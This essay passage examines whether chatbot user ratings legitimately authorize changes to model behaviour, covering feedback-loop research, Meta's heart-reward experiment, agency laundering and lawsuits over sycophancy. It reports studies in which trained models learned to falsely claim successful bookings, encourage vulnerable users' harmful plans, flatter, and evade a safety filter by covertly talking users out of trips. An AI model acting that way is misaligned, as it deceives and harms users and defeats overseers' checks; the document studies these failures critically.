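Suppose a chatbot fails to book a flight, but the user cannot see the failure. Users give a thumbs-up to 30 per cent of the rated replies that admit the failure and 90 per cent of those that falsely report success. At first, the chatbot lies in 1 of every 100 such conversations. In 10,000 rated conversations, the 100 lies receive 90 thumbs-ups and 10 thumbs-downs, while the 9,900 honest replies receive 2,970 thumbs-ups and 6,930 thumbs-downs.

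Honest replies get far more thumbs-ups in total, but lies score higher on average, and training favors the kind of reply with the higher average. The next version of the model therefore lies more often, which produces more examples of successful lies, and the following round of training makes lying more likely still.

The model can influence its ratings without intending to. A thumbs-up doesn't record why a user liked a reply, so the same rating produces the same reward whether the reply helped the user, matched an existing taste for agreement, or changed the user's beliefs or mood so that they judged it more kindly.

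Influence can also build up over time. A model that reassures someone every day for a month may leave them less willing to hear criticism, and so more likely to reward reassurance later. Training on return visits can directly reward this influence, but training that scores each reply separately doesn't, because the benefit comes in later conversations.

OpenAI has promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that scoring a system over a longer period has mixed effects. It can discourage clickbait, which attracts clicks at first but loses users' trust. But it also makes slow forms of influence possible, and gives their later gains time to outweigh their initial losses.

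### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran this feedback loop in an experiment. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, played by other language models, which gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process with the new version until the ratings stopped improving.

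They used about 128,000 opening situations, divided among four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking | A booking fails where the user cannot see it | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks |
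| Politics | The user's question reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The original model had almost always behaved acceptably, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. The same happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, including the 27-billion-parameter version.

In these first tests, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value a hard truth, so the researchers also tested mixed populations. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while treating everyone else properly. In one pair of nearly identical cases, changing only the description of the user's character changed the advice. The effect persisted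 even when the descriptions did not call the vulnerable users gullible.

This result is a problem for anyone who treats ratings as collective approval. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are vulnerable, and harmful encouragement raises their thumbs-up rate from 20 to 95 per cent. If nothing changes for the other 980, the overall rate rises by 1.5 points. An A/B test would then show a small improvement, even though nearly all the users whose ratings it counted would never have seen the harmful encouragement that caused it.

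One of the two kinds of safeguard Williams and colleagues tried was mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up as much as three-quarters of the data, the model trained on therapy conversations remained harmful, although it did better on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A developer relying on those tests might have thought the safeguard had worked.

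The other was to have GPT-4o-mini screen out harmful conversations before the model trained on them. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned another way to avoid bad ratings that was harder to detect. It steered users away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

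### What simulated users cannot show

The experiment shows what training on exploitable feedback can do, but not how much real chatbot feedback is exploitable. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some users reward harmful replies. In the advice conversations, they also arranged for users who took the harmful action to have a good experience, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

Simulated users can behave very differently under other instructions. In one experiment in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), they praise features such as clarity or usefulness and accept refusals without complaint. Real users probably include people like each kind, but no simulation can measure the proportions.

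The simulated users' conversations also lasted only one or two turns, and no change in their preferences carried over into the next round of training. The experiment therefore tests whether a model learns to get high ratings by harmful means, but not whether months of use change what people want from it.

Williams and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with real people, because it would have been costly and raised ethical problems. They point to a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions. Users give models more to exploit than those annotators did, because users often reveal a great deal about themselves, whereas a model usually has no information about the annotator judging its reply.

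### Evidence from real users

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. An automated classifier flagged conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, or in which a user handed value judgements or personal decisions to Claude. The flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

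The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually occurred. When users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, the share of thumbs-ups was still above average. When users seemed to have acted or made judgements against their own values, it was well below average, and users expressed regret in many of those conversations. Users who believe something false because of the model have no reason to give a thumbs-down, unlike users who realize that something has gone wrong.

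These figures cannot show how the same people would have rated a different reply. Severe cases were also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe problem, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

The researchers also wrote 360 prompts designed to invite harmful replies and had a reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, choose among up to 32 replies to each. Its choices barely changed the rate of harmful replies, whereas raw thumbs ratings would have suggested a clear preference for harmful replies. This gives developers some reassurance, since their other training data may weaken the incentive without removing it.

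Other studies examine whether using a model changes what people want later. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked to their version every weekday for four weeks. At first they found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who had used the warmer versions ended the month about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. A separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once showed no such effect a month later.

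So a model can make people want something more even as they enjoy it less. If they act on that desire, they will return more often, which will look like growing satisfaction even though their ratings fall.

Preferences shifted similarly in a study run with OpenAI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) had 981 people talk to ChatGPT daily for 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, the share who would choose an AI for discussing personal issues rose from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent. Among those assigned impersonal topics, it barely changed, from 20.2 to 19.0 per cent. In separate experiments, a single five-minute conversation with an AI about an emotional experience made people more likely to choose an AI next time, including those who had originally asked for a human.

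*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested flattery more directly, in a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Participants preferred discussing personal problems with friends and family over discussing them with an AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used a sycophantic chatbot than among those who used a neutral one. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with their social lives.

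The same researchers report a result that helps the defender. They had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. The conversations were short, so most of that preference probably reflects tastes people already had. But the chatbots had no labels, and each participant chose just after the sycophantic one had agreed with them.

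None of these studies trained a model on its participants' ratings and then tested the result on the same people. None tested whether people who use a flattering model come to approve of flattery in general, though Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that some users may tire of it. But the studies show that a chatbot can change the preferences on which later feedback depends, so a developer cannot take for granted that ratings are independent of the model's influence.

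### Judging by earlier, current or later preferences

If a model changes what people want, a developer has to decide which of their preferences to use in judging the model. Standard methods assume that a person will always score the same action the same way. Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical framework in which the score depends on the person's state of mind, including beliefs, emotions and preferences. An AI's actions can change that state, so the person can score the same action differently after the AI has influenced them.

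They illustrate this with Bob, whose recommendation system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and rates the first one −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. The ratings for three recommendations in a row can therefore be totaled in three ways.

| Whose preferences count | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's earlier preferences | −100 − 100 − 100 | −300 |
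| Bob's preferences at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 | +100 |
| Bob's later preferences | +100 + 100 + 100 | +300 |

The system should leave Bob alone according to his earlier preferences, but according to his later ones, changing him was right from the start. If each moment is judged by the preferences he has at that moment, the change is worthwhile from the third recommendation onwards. Carroll and colleagues think that ordinary training on human feedback resembles judging by later preferences, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it has already had its effect on them.

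Relying on earlier preferences avoids this problem but creates another, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. They imagine Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot first learns his preferences. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, even though Charlie might otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again may not help, because the chatbot may have kept him in the state of mind in which he approves of it.

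They compare eight ways of choosing among a person's preferences and find that each either permits influence the person may not want or is too cautious to be practical. One of their own proposals requires the AI's actions to be at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. This protects both the earlier and the later Bob, but in his case it means the AI can only do nothing.

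### A majority made by three releases

The same problem arises when the preferences of a whole population change. Suppose a chatbot has 100 users, of whom 40 favour flattery and 60 would reject a more flattering model. The developer releases one anyway, then two more, and using each version persuades another five users to favour flattery.

| Stage | Favour flattery | Oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first release | 40 | 60 |
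| After the first release | 45 | 55 |
| After the second release | 50 | 50 |
| After the third release | 55 | 45 |

The final population accepts the change by 55 to 45, but none of the three releases had majority support when it went out. If the developer had needed a majority before each release, it could not have made the first one, and the share in favour would have stayed at 40 per cent.

The final majority's approval cannot by itself authorize the releases that created that majority. If it could, a developer without majority support could always gain it by continuing to release flattering models. At the same rate, all 100 users would approve after twelve releases. A developer would also appear to have more authority if its model changed users more effectively.

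The first population should not have a permanent veto either. Some of the original opponents may have disliked flattery only because they had never tried a warmer chatbot, and people are entitled to change their minds. Ignoring everything they learned from using the model would produce the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe.

The outcome therefore depends on how the 15 converts changed their minds. Without them, flattery loses by 45 to 40. A majority of the 100 users is 51, so at least 11 of the 15 must have come to approve of flattery in a way that doesn't undermine their approval. Suppose five approve only because the chatbot convinced them that their mediocre work was excellent, and would change back if they knew. The vote is then tied at 50 to 50.

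A developer looking only at percentages could not tell whether anyone had changed their mind. If the model's flattery drove 27 of the 60 original opponents to stop using the chatbot, 40 of the remaining 73 users, or about 55 per cent, would favour flattery even if no one's opinion had changed.

### Teaching, advertising and popular products

An obvious objection is that this standard would invalidate almost all approval, since few people's preferences are independent of the things they have used. Popular products change what people expect, teachers shape their pupils' tastes, and advertisers try to create demand.

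Economists have had a similar argument about consumer goods. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith wrote that "one cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants" (quoted in Econlib's *John Kenneth Galbraith*). Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that acquired desires can still be important, since almost everything in human culture depends on them. Independent Institute's *Steve Jobs and John Kenneth Galbraith on the Dependence Effect* gives the iPad as a modern example of a product nobody wanted until Apple made it.

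Hayek's reply shows that acquired tastes matter. If people come to enjoy a warmer chatbot, their enjoyment is real, and a developer has a reason to provide it. But Apple's right to make iPads doesn't depend on its customers' enthusiasm, and a school's authority to teach chemistry doesn't depend on pupils learning to love the subject. In the argument from ratings, the developer's authority comes from users' approval, so influence on that approval can be a problem for the argument even if it would be harmless in a shop.

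Even so, not all influence can invalidate approval, or nobody's approval of a model they had used would count. Aytac raises a related objection to Bernard Williams's principle. People may accept a government partly because its power over others has shaped their social identity, even though it has never coerced them into accepting it. Aytac thinks the principle should exclude only acceptance that depends on domination, including subtle domination. Similarly, a chatbot's influence might invalidate users' approval only if it misleads them or exploits their weaknesses.

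Bernard Williams suggested asking whether a person would still have reason to accept a claim after learning how they came to accept it. Someone who learns that they accept it only because another person's power made them do so has no reason left to accept it. A pupil who learns how her teacher got her interested in chemistry can still see for herself that it is interesting. But the entrepreneur who learns that her chatbot praises every business plan loses her main reason for trusting its praise.

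This test depends on both how the influence works and what it achieves. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) makes a similar distinction. In experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India, it measures how often a model uses manipulative methods separately from how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. Good evidence may change people's beliefs a lot, and manipulation may fail to change them. So the size of a shift in users' opinions doesn't show whether their approval still counts.

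People can also resist influence more easily when they can recognize it and compare it with something else. Most adults know that advertisements are meant to sell them something, and they see advertisements for rival products. Pupils have other teachers, and someone other than their own teacher may mark their exams. By contrast, a chatbot's user may mistake its agreement for an impartial opinion, and the conversation is private, so nobody else is there to disagree.

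These tests leave some hard cases. Someone may use a warm chatbot for a month, come to prefer it, read about Kirk and colleagues' findings and still prefer it. That approval is as good as most people's approval of anything they have grown used to. A thumbs-up for a flight booking that never went through is worth nothing as approval, because the user would withdraw it on learning that the booking had failed. Ordinary ratings look the same in both cases.

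## Who answers for how the signals are weighted

The fifth premise is that the developer only carries out what users choose through their ratings, like an official who counts votes without choosing the winner. But if the developer's own decisions determine the effect of the ratings, the developer is responsible for the result, no matter how many people gave ratings or how well they understood them.

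The developer makes at least four decisions between a user's click and a new model: which signals to collect, how to sample them, how much weight to give each one, and which version to release. OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of reward signals and their relative weights shapes how ChatGPT behaves, but it has not published the weights. Meta has published the weights from one experiment and what happened when its researchers changed them.

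### Meta's experiment with hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's Llama 3 on the heart emojis that people attach to replies from the company's chatbot, Meta AI.

The researchers could have used many other signals, such as whether a user continues the conversation or comes back the next day. They compared hearts, thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs by how well each predicted that a new user would still be active in the second week. A 10-percentage-point rise in a user's first-day rate of hearts was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of staying, compared with 5 per cent higher odds for thumbs-ups and 7 per cent lower odds for thumbs-downs. They chose hearts partly for this reason and partly because hearts were plentiful enough and clearly positive. They add that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes".

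Using hearts as the signal left out most complaints, because a heart can't express dislike. Someone who finds a gushing reply irritating doesn't give it a heart, but neither does someone who finds it adequate, and Meta labelled both cases as negative in its training data. Suppose that, in a million replies, a new style earns 280 extra hearts and irritates the readers of 5,000 other replies. The share of replies that receive hearts would reflect only the gain. Thumbs-downs, which Meta was already collecting, might have revealed some of the irritation.

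Users gave hearts to only about 0.1 per cent of the chatbot's messages, too few for efficient training, so the researchers next assembled a million examples in which 10 per cent had hearts. They used these to train a reward model to predict the chance of a heart. The model tended to give low scores to refusals, even proper ones, because users seldom give hearts to refusals. Filtering out the examples responsible barely helped, so the researchers left them in and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract their effect.

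Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta saw in A/B tests. But the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety had a weight of 0.3. A reward model trained on expert annotators' choices scored helpfulness. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

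| Result | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7 per cent at the lower weight and 28 per cent at the higher one. The first gain is uncertain, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million replies. A correct interval would probably be wider, because the calculation treats prompts as independent, even though one person may send many.

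Helpfulness fell by about 4 per cent at the lower weight and 16 per cent at the higher one, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the scores have no natural zero. Under the standard formula for comparisons, if two replies' scores differ by as much as the averages for weights 0 and 0.3, an annotator would pick the more helpful reply about 56 per cent of the time, which is a noticeable but not drastic loss.

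The model also became more cheerful and began to say goodbye for no reason. People often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

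The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where people are also especially likely to give hearts. Someone who asks the same chatbot about a tax form gets a tone shaped by hearts that other people gave, mostly in very different conversations.

The version with a weight of 0.3 would have won if hearts were counted as votes, but Han and colleagues preferred the version with a weight of 0.1, which they thought struck "a healthy balance" between hearts and helpfulness. They were surely right to distrust hearts earned by needless goodbyes. But they used their own judgement to decide when hearts had stopped measuring what they cared about, and they did so after seeing the results for each weight.

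### Two weights, one set of ratings

A weighted sum, like the one for the business plan, can show how much Meta's choice of weight mattered. Meta trained on each reward with its own set of prompts, so adding up three scores for the same reply simplifies what it did. With *H* for helpfulness, *S* for safety, *L* for the predicted love reaction and *w* for the weight on love, the total reward is:

*R* = 0.7*H* + 0.3*S* + *wL*

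Suppose someone shows the chatbot a short story and the model can give either a candid or a flattering reply. The scores are invented, but the two values of *w* are Meta's.

| Reply | *H* | *S* | *L* | *R* if *w* = 0.1 | *R* if *w* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.850 | 0.890 |
| Flattering | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.835 | 1.015 |

Training would favour the candid reply at the lower weight and the flattering reply at the higher one. Without the love score, the candid reply leads by 0.085. The flattering reply's love score is 0.7 higher, so it overtakes the candid reply once 0.7*w* exceeds 0.085, or when *w* is above about 0.12. The users' ratings are the same in both cases, so the outcomes differ because of the engineers' choice of *w*.

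Ratings still have some influence. If the flattering reply had a love score of only 0.4, the candid reply would win at both weights. Users and the developer therefore produce the result together. A defender of the fifth premise could say the same is true of every election, since somebody has to write the counting rules.

The rules of an election don't usually let the person counting the votes decide how much they matter. An official might combine a public vote with an expert panel's verdict, and be free to decide after the count whether the public vote makes up a tenth or a quarter of the result. Whenever the public and the panel disagree, that official may be choosing the winner. A developer that tries several weights for user feedback and keeps the version of the model it likes best has the same power.

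No weight is neutral. At zero, users' hearts have no effect, and at a very high weight little else does. Even equal weights aren't neutral, because their effect depends on the scale of each score, which sampling can change. Suppose one reply has a 0.1 per cent chance of a heart and another has a 0.2 per cent chance. A reward model trained on hearts at their natural frequency would score them 0.001 and 0.002. If the developer raises hearts from 0.1 to 10 per cent of the training data, an accurate reward model would score the same replies about 0.10 and 0.18. The gap between the scores is then about 80 times as large, so at the same weight it adds about 80 times as much to a weighted sum. A developer could therefore greatly increase the influence of user feedback while truthfully saying it had not changed the weight.

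### Agency laundering

If a developer's choice of weights decided the outcome, and the developer then tells people that users chose it, the developer is presenting its own decision as the users'. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham call this wrong "agency laundering", by analogy with money laundering, in which criminals hide illegal cash by mixing it with a legitimate business's takings.

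Their account starts from responsibility. People are morally responsible for an outcome if they have a relevant duty, their actions are a key part of the explanation for the outcome, and they have the necessary capacities, including access to the relevant information. Other people may then ask them to explain their reasons. An agent, which can be a person or perhaps a company, launders its agency when it meets five conditions:

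1. It is morally responsible for some area.
2. It ensures that a process, person or other entity has a causal role in that area.
3. It attributes morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability, to what that process or person does.
4. It thereby obscures how much of the outcome it caused itself.
5. As a result, it fails to account adequately for events for which it is responsible.

In the main example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject but would rather not face the colleagues who teach it. She sets up a committee of people she knows want to abolish it. When the teachers complain, she tells them the committee decided. Her colleagues can't ask for her reasons because they think she had none.

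The fifth condition distinguishes her from a head who refers the question to a committee because she believes the department should be run democratically. This second head may also know how the committee will vote, but she hasn't arranged the vote. She only has to explain why she set up the committee.

Uber's app, for example, encouraged drivers to go where it predicted higher "surge" fares. If enough drivers went, the extra supply could bring fares back to normal before the drivers picked anyone up. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said of surge pricing, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Rubel and colleagues reply that Uber designed the pricing system and used it to attract the drivers. They do not object to Uber's reminders that a driver is close to an earnings goal, because the company was open about using the reminders to keep people driving.

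OpenAI met the first three conditions when it launched the April update. It was responsible for ChatGPT's behaviour, it let users' reactions influence training and selection, and it treated those reactions as reliable enough to outweigh its testers' doubts. It is doubtful that OpenAI met the fourth condition, which is attributing the decision to someone else. It told the public very little about the decision, which was a fault, but it did not announce that users had chosen the new personality.

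OpenAI's later account makes the charge harder to sustain. In it, the company admitted that the launch had been "the wrong call", rightly accepted responsibility for interpreting feedback correctly, and promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. However, "interpret" understates OpenAI's role, because it suggests that the company only misread a message from users. OpenAI had also chosen to add the thumbs signal and had set its weight, and it did not explain why it chose that weight. Its account also left out the return rate that had helped HH win its test.

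A developer would come much closer to agency laundering if it defended a change by claiming that users had authorized it. The claim would be persuasive because ratings come from real people and seem neutral. Anyone who objected would appear to be disagreeing with millions of other users, and would have no obvious reason to ask about signals and weights they had never heard of. Rubel and colleagues think an agent can launder its agency even over a permissible decision, so the change itself need not have been wrong. They leave open how far laundering has to be intentional, so a product team that sincerely believed its numbers could perhaps do it by accident.

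Blaming the complexity of training can work the same way. Rubel and colleagues imagine a toymaker whose robot toy knocks over a child, and who then claims nobody could have predicted how it would learn. That excuse fails if the toymaker sold the toy without testing it properly. OpenAI did not expect its combined changes to make GPT-4o so flattering, but it could have tested for sycophancy, as Anthropic had been able to do since 2022.

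Developers can still use ratings. A Wisconsin judge sentencing Eric Loomis consulted a computer program's estimate of the risk that Loomis would reoffend, but also gave his own reasons for the sentence. The state's supreme court allowed this, and ruled that other factors must support any use of such scores. Rubel and colleagues think the ruling prevents judges from using the program to avoid responsibility for their decisions. By the same standard, a developer can rely on ratings if it states its own reasons for giving them the weight it does.

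### What attorneys general and plaintiffs have alleged

US attorneys general have treated developers as responsible for how they use ratings. In December 2025, a coalition of 42 wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic, about sycophantic and delusional replies. They warned that giving human feedback, such as short-term thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, "too much influence" could make a model more sycophantic in ways its developer didn't intend. They wrote that even after release, "the onus falls on the company" to watch for harmful replies and correct them.

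In the letter, the attorneys general warned that the companies might be breaking state laws on product defects, warnings to users, deceptive practices and children's privacy. They asked each company to name executives responsible for sycophancy and for product releases, and to keep safety decisions separate from efforts to increase revenue. They also asked any company that found sycophantic replies to publish the specific changes it made to training. In *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), Pennsylvania Attorney General Dave Sunday, one of the coalition's leaders, said that producers must ensure their software is safe before selling it.

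The attorneys general also wanted everyone who provides human feedback for training to receive mandatory instruction about sycophancy. A company can instruct the annotators it hires, but it could hardly instruct hundreds of millions of users. Taken literally, the request would make it hard for a company to train on users' ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, named both OpenAI and Sam Altman as defendants. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, the suit treats sycophancy as a designed feature of GPT-4o and cites OpenAI's admission that the model's replies had become skewed. On 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI separately, using the same lawyers and much of the same text. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) explains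 that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. The states also present the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users, increase engagement and make people dependent.

Private plaintiffs make similar claims. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) attributes a man's near-death to OpenAI's "design choices" and alleges that the company built GPT-4o to maximize engagement. The organization and its partners had already filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California's state courts, which are handling many of them together, and they filed four more on 14 October.

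Courts may reject these allegations, and OpenAI contests its liability. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argued that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. Those arguments concern what OpenAI could foresee and what it owed to others, not whether users had approved of how ChatGPT behaved.

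The lawsuits also differ from the attorneys general's letter on intent. The letter describes sycophancy as a side effect that developers may not have wanted, while the lawsuits describe it as a means of keeping people engaged. The difference could matter a great deal in court, but in both accounts the company decided how much influence users' reactions would have.

Legal liability is separate from authorization. A surgeon who has a patient's full consent may still be liable for operating carelessly. A court could find OpenAI liable for harm, or clear it, without deciding who had the right to change GPT-4o's values or whether users had authorized the change.

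### Whether overriding users is paternalistic

If OpenAI had listened to its testers and kept HH from the public, a few employees would have denied it to the people in the A/B test, who had liked it. That looks like paternalism, or overriding people's choices for their own good. If developers may discount ratings whenever they think users like the wrong things, a small group of staff can impose its taste on hundreds of millions of adults.

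Han and colleagues make a related case for user feedback. They argue that ordinary training on annotators' judgements optimizes for "proxy preferences defined by researchers", because annotators follow company guidelines that may miss real users' goals and values. They call users "the people who matter most". Their results give this some support. People gave more hearts to a warmer model, which at the lower weight lost little helpfulness. A company that relied on annotators' checklists or measured only what its experts valued might never have noticed that people wanted warmth.

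This is a good reason to give users' reactions some weight. But hearts are a proxy that researchers defined. Meta's staff chose hearts over other signals, decided that the absence of a heart should count as negative, and judged signals partly by whether they predicted continued use of the company's product. Han and colleagues describe hearts as practical proxies, not a direct measure of satisfaction. Their method moves some influence from annotators to users, but the researchers still decide how much.

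The charge of paternalism also requires that the developer override a choice the user made. If a woman instructs her chatbot to be warm and encouraging, and the developer, thinking warmth is bad for her, makes it ignore the instruction, she has a real complaint. A user who reacts with a heart to a chatbot's friendly goodbye shows that she liked that message, but she isn't telling the developer how the model should treat everyone. The developer doesn't overrule her by declining to give hearts more weight.

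Raising the weight on hearts also has a downside, since a default that suits users who give hearts will annoy some who don't. Whichever weight the developer chooses, some users get a model they would not have picked.

Refusing to mislead someone is not paternalistic. Many investors would enjoy hearing that their savings had grown, and would rate a bank highly for saying so. But a bank that reports a loss isn't overriding their choices for their own good, because they never chose to be told something false. The same applies to a chatbot that tells a writer her story is weak when she has asked for an honest opinion.

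The objection is strongest where nobody is deceived. An adult who uses a chatbot for role-play may know exactly what it is and want it to be affectionate. Meta's gains were largest in such conversations. A developer that makes the chatbot colder for this user's own good is acting paternalistically and needs a better justification than its staff's distaste. Evidence of harm could justify the change, such as findings that people who use warm chatbots come to want AI companionship more while enjoying the chatbots less. Developers need less justification with children, because most people accept that adults should sometimes overrule them.

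Letting users choose among personalities would often avoid the problem. But even where the objection succeeds, it shows only that the developer should have given users' wishes more weight, not that users made the decision.

### Whether users could set the weights

A developer could let users choose the weights. It might explain that a higher *w* makes the chatbot warmer but somewhat less candid, and ask people which weight they prefer. This would be much closer to a decision by users than a thumbs-up is.

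Somebody would still have to combine the users' answers into one number. Suppose five users choose 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. The median (the middle answer) is 0.1 and the mean is 0.15. In the short story example, the winning reply changes from candid to flattering near 0.12, so the candid reply wins if the developer uses the median and the flattering one wins if it uses the mean. Both methods are reasonable, but whoever chooses between them after reading the answers decides how the model will behave.

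The number would also mean little unless users controlled the scale of the scores. If they settled on 0.1 and the engineers later doubled every love score, the effect would be the same as raising the weight to 0.2, and the flattering reply would win even though nobody had changed the users' decision. It would make more sense to ask people about behaviour they can recognize, such as how directly a chatbot should criticize a weak story, and have the engineers adjust the weights until the model behaved that way. People could then check the result by reading the model's replies.

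The developer now decides what to ask, whom to ask and how to count the answers, so the same question may seem to arise about those choices. Coyne answers a similar objection to giving annotators authority. He points out that the designers choose the values in question and the method of counting, but can in principle stay out of the process once it is running.

Moving the question to how feedback is weighted can therefore be an improvement. Every voting system began with rules that the voters had not voted on, but that doesn't make every vote a sham. The improvement depends on whether the developer can still steer the result. A developer that publishes the question and the counting rule beforehand, then accepts an answer it dislikes, is letting users decide, while one that keeps adjusting the weights until users appear to agree with it is making the decision itself.

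Even the organizer of a real vote has something to explain. Rubel and colleagues mention David Cameron, who as British prime minister called the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, partly to ease tensions in his own party. He later defended himself by pointing out that he had promised the vote in advance and that Parliament had legislated for it. Rubel and colleagues leave readers to judge whether that defense adequately accounts for his part in the outcome. Similarly, a developer that let users choose between a weight of 0.1 and a weight of 0.3 would still have to explain why it offered those two.

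## Procedures that could authorize a change in a model's values

A developer that wants the public to decide how its chatbot behaves needs more than a thumbs-up button, because it has to describe the change it proposes, settle who may take part, ask them about the change itself, and promise beforehand to act on the answer. AI companies have tried parts of this. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) reports an early trial at Anthropic, and OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey about the company's Model Spec. The table compares both with ratings and with two options in which each user decides only for themselves.

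| Procedure | Who takes part | What they are told | What they answer | Does the result bind the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Users who choose to rate | Nothing about a change | Did I like this reply? | No |
| Anthropic's trial | 1,002 American adults | Their answers will become rules for a chatbot | Which principles should it follow? | Only for a research model |
| OpenAI's survey | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | A prompt and four replies | Which reply is best, and why? | No |
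| Announced opt-in test | Volunteers | What will change and what may go wrong | Do I want this version? | Only if the developer promises |
| Personal setting | Any user | The options on offer | How should it treat me? | Yes, within the developer's limits |

### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic trains its models partly by Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to follow a written list of principles called a constitution. The company's staff had put together the existing constitution. For the trial, they worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an outside organization, to let members of the public write another.

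The organizers recruited a group of adults that matched the American population by age, gender, income and region. They turned away people who had never come across generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, a website where large groups vote on one another's statements. Each person voted on at least 30 statements about how an AI should behave and could then add new ones. Participants cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense and ideas they thought a constitution could not put into effect, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

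To choose which statements to keep, the researchers used an algorithm to sort the participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion. A statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second that agreed. Statements scoring above about 0.72 went into the constitution.

Suppose one group has 700 members and the other has 300. If 95 per cent of the larger group and 50 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 82 per cent of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.475 and fails. A statement that 86 per cent of each group supports scores 0.74 and passes. No statement can pass unless at least 72 per cent of each group agrees, so the formula is stricter than *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests by calling the process a kind of majority rule. The formula protects the smaller group from rules it dislikes,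 but also prevents either group from passing a rule that only its own members want.

The researchers set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, because they thought matching that number would make training more likely to work.

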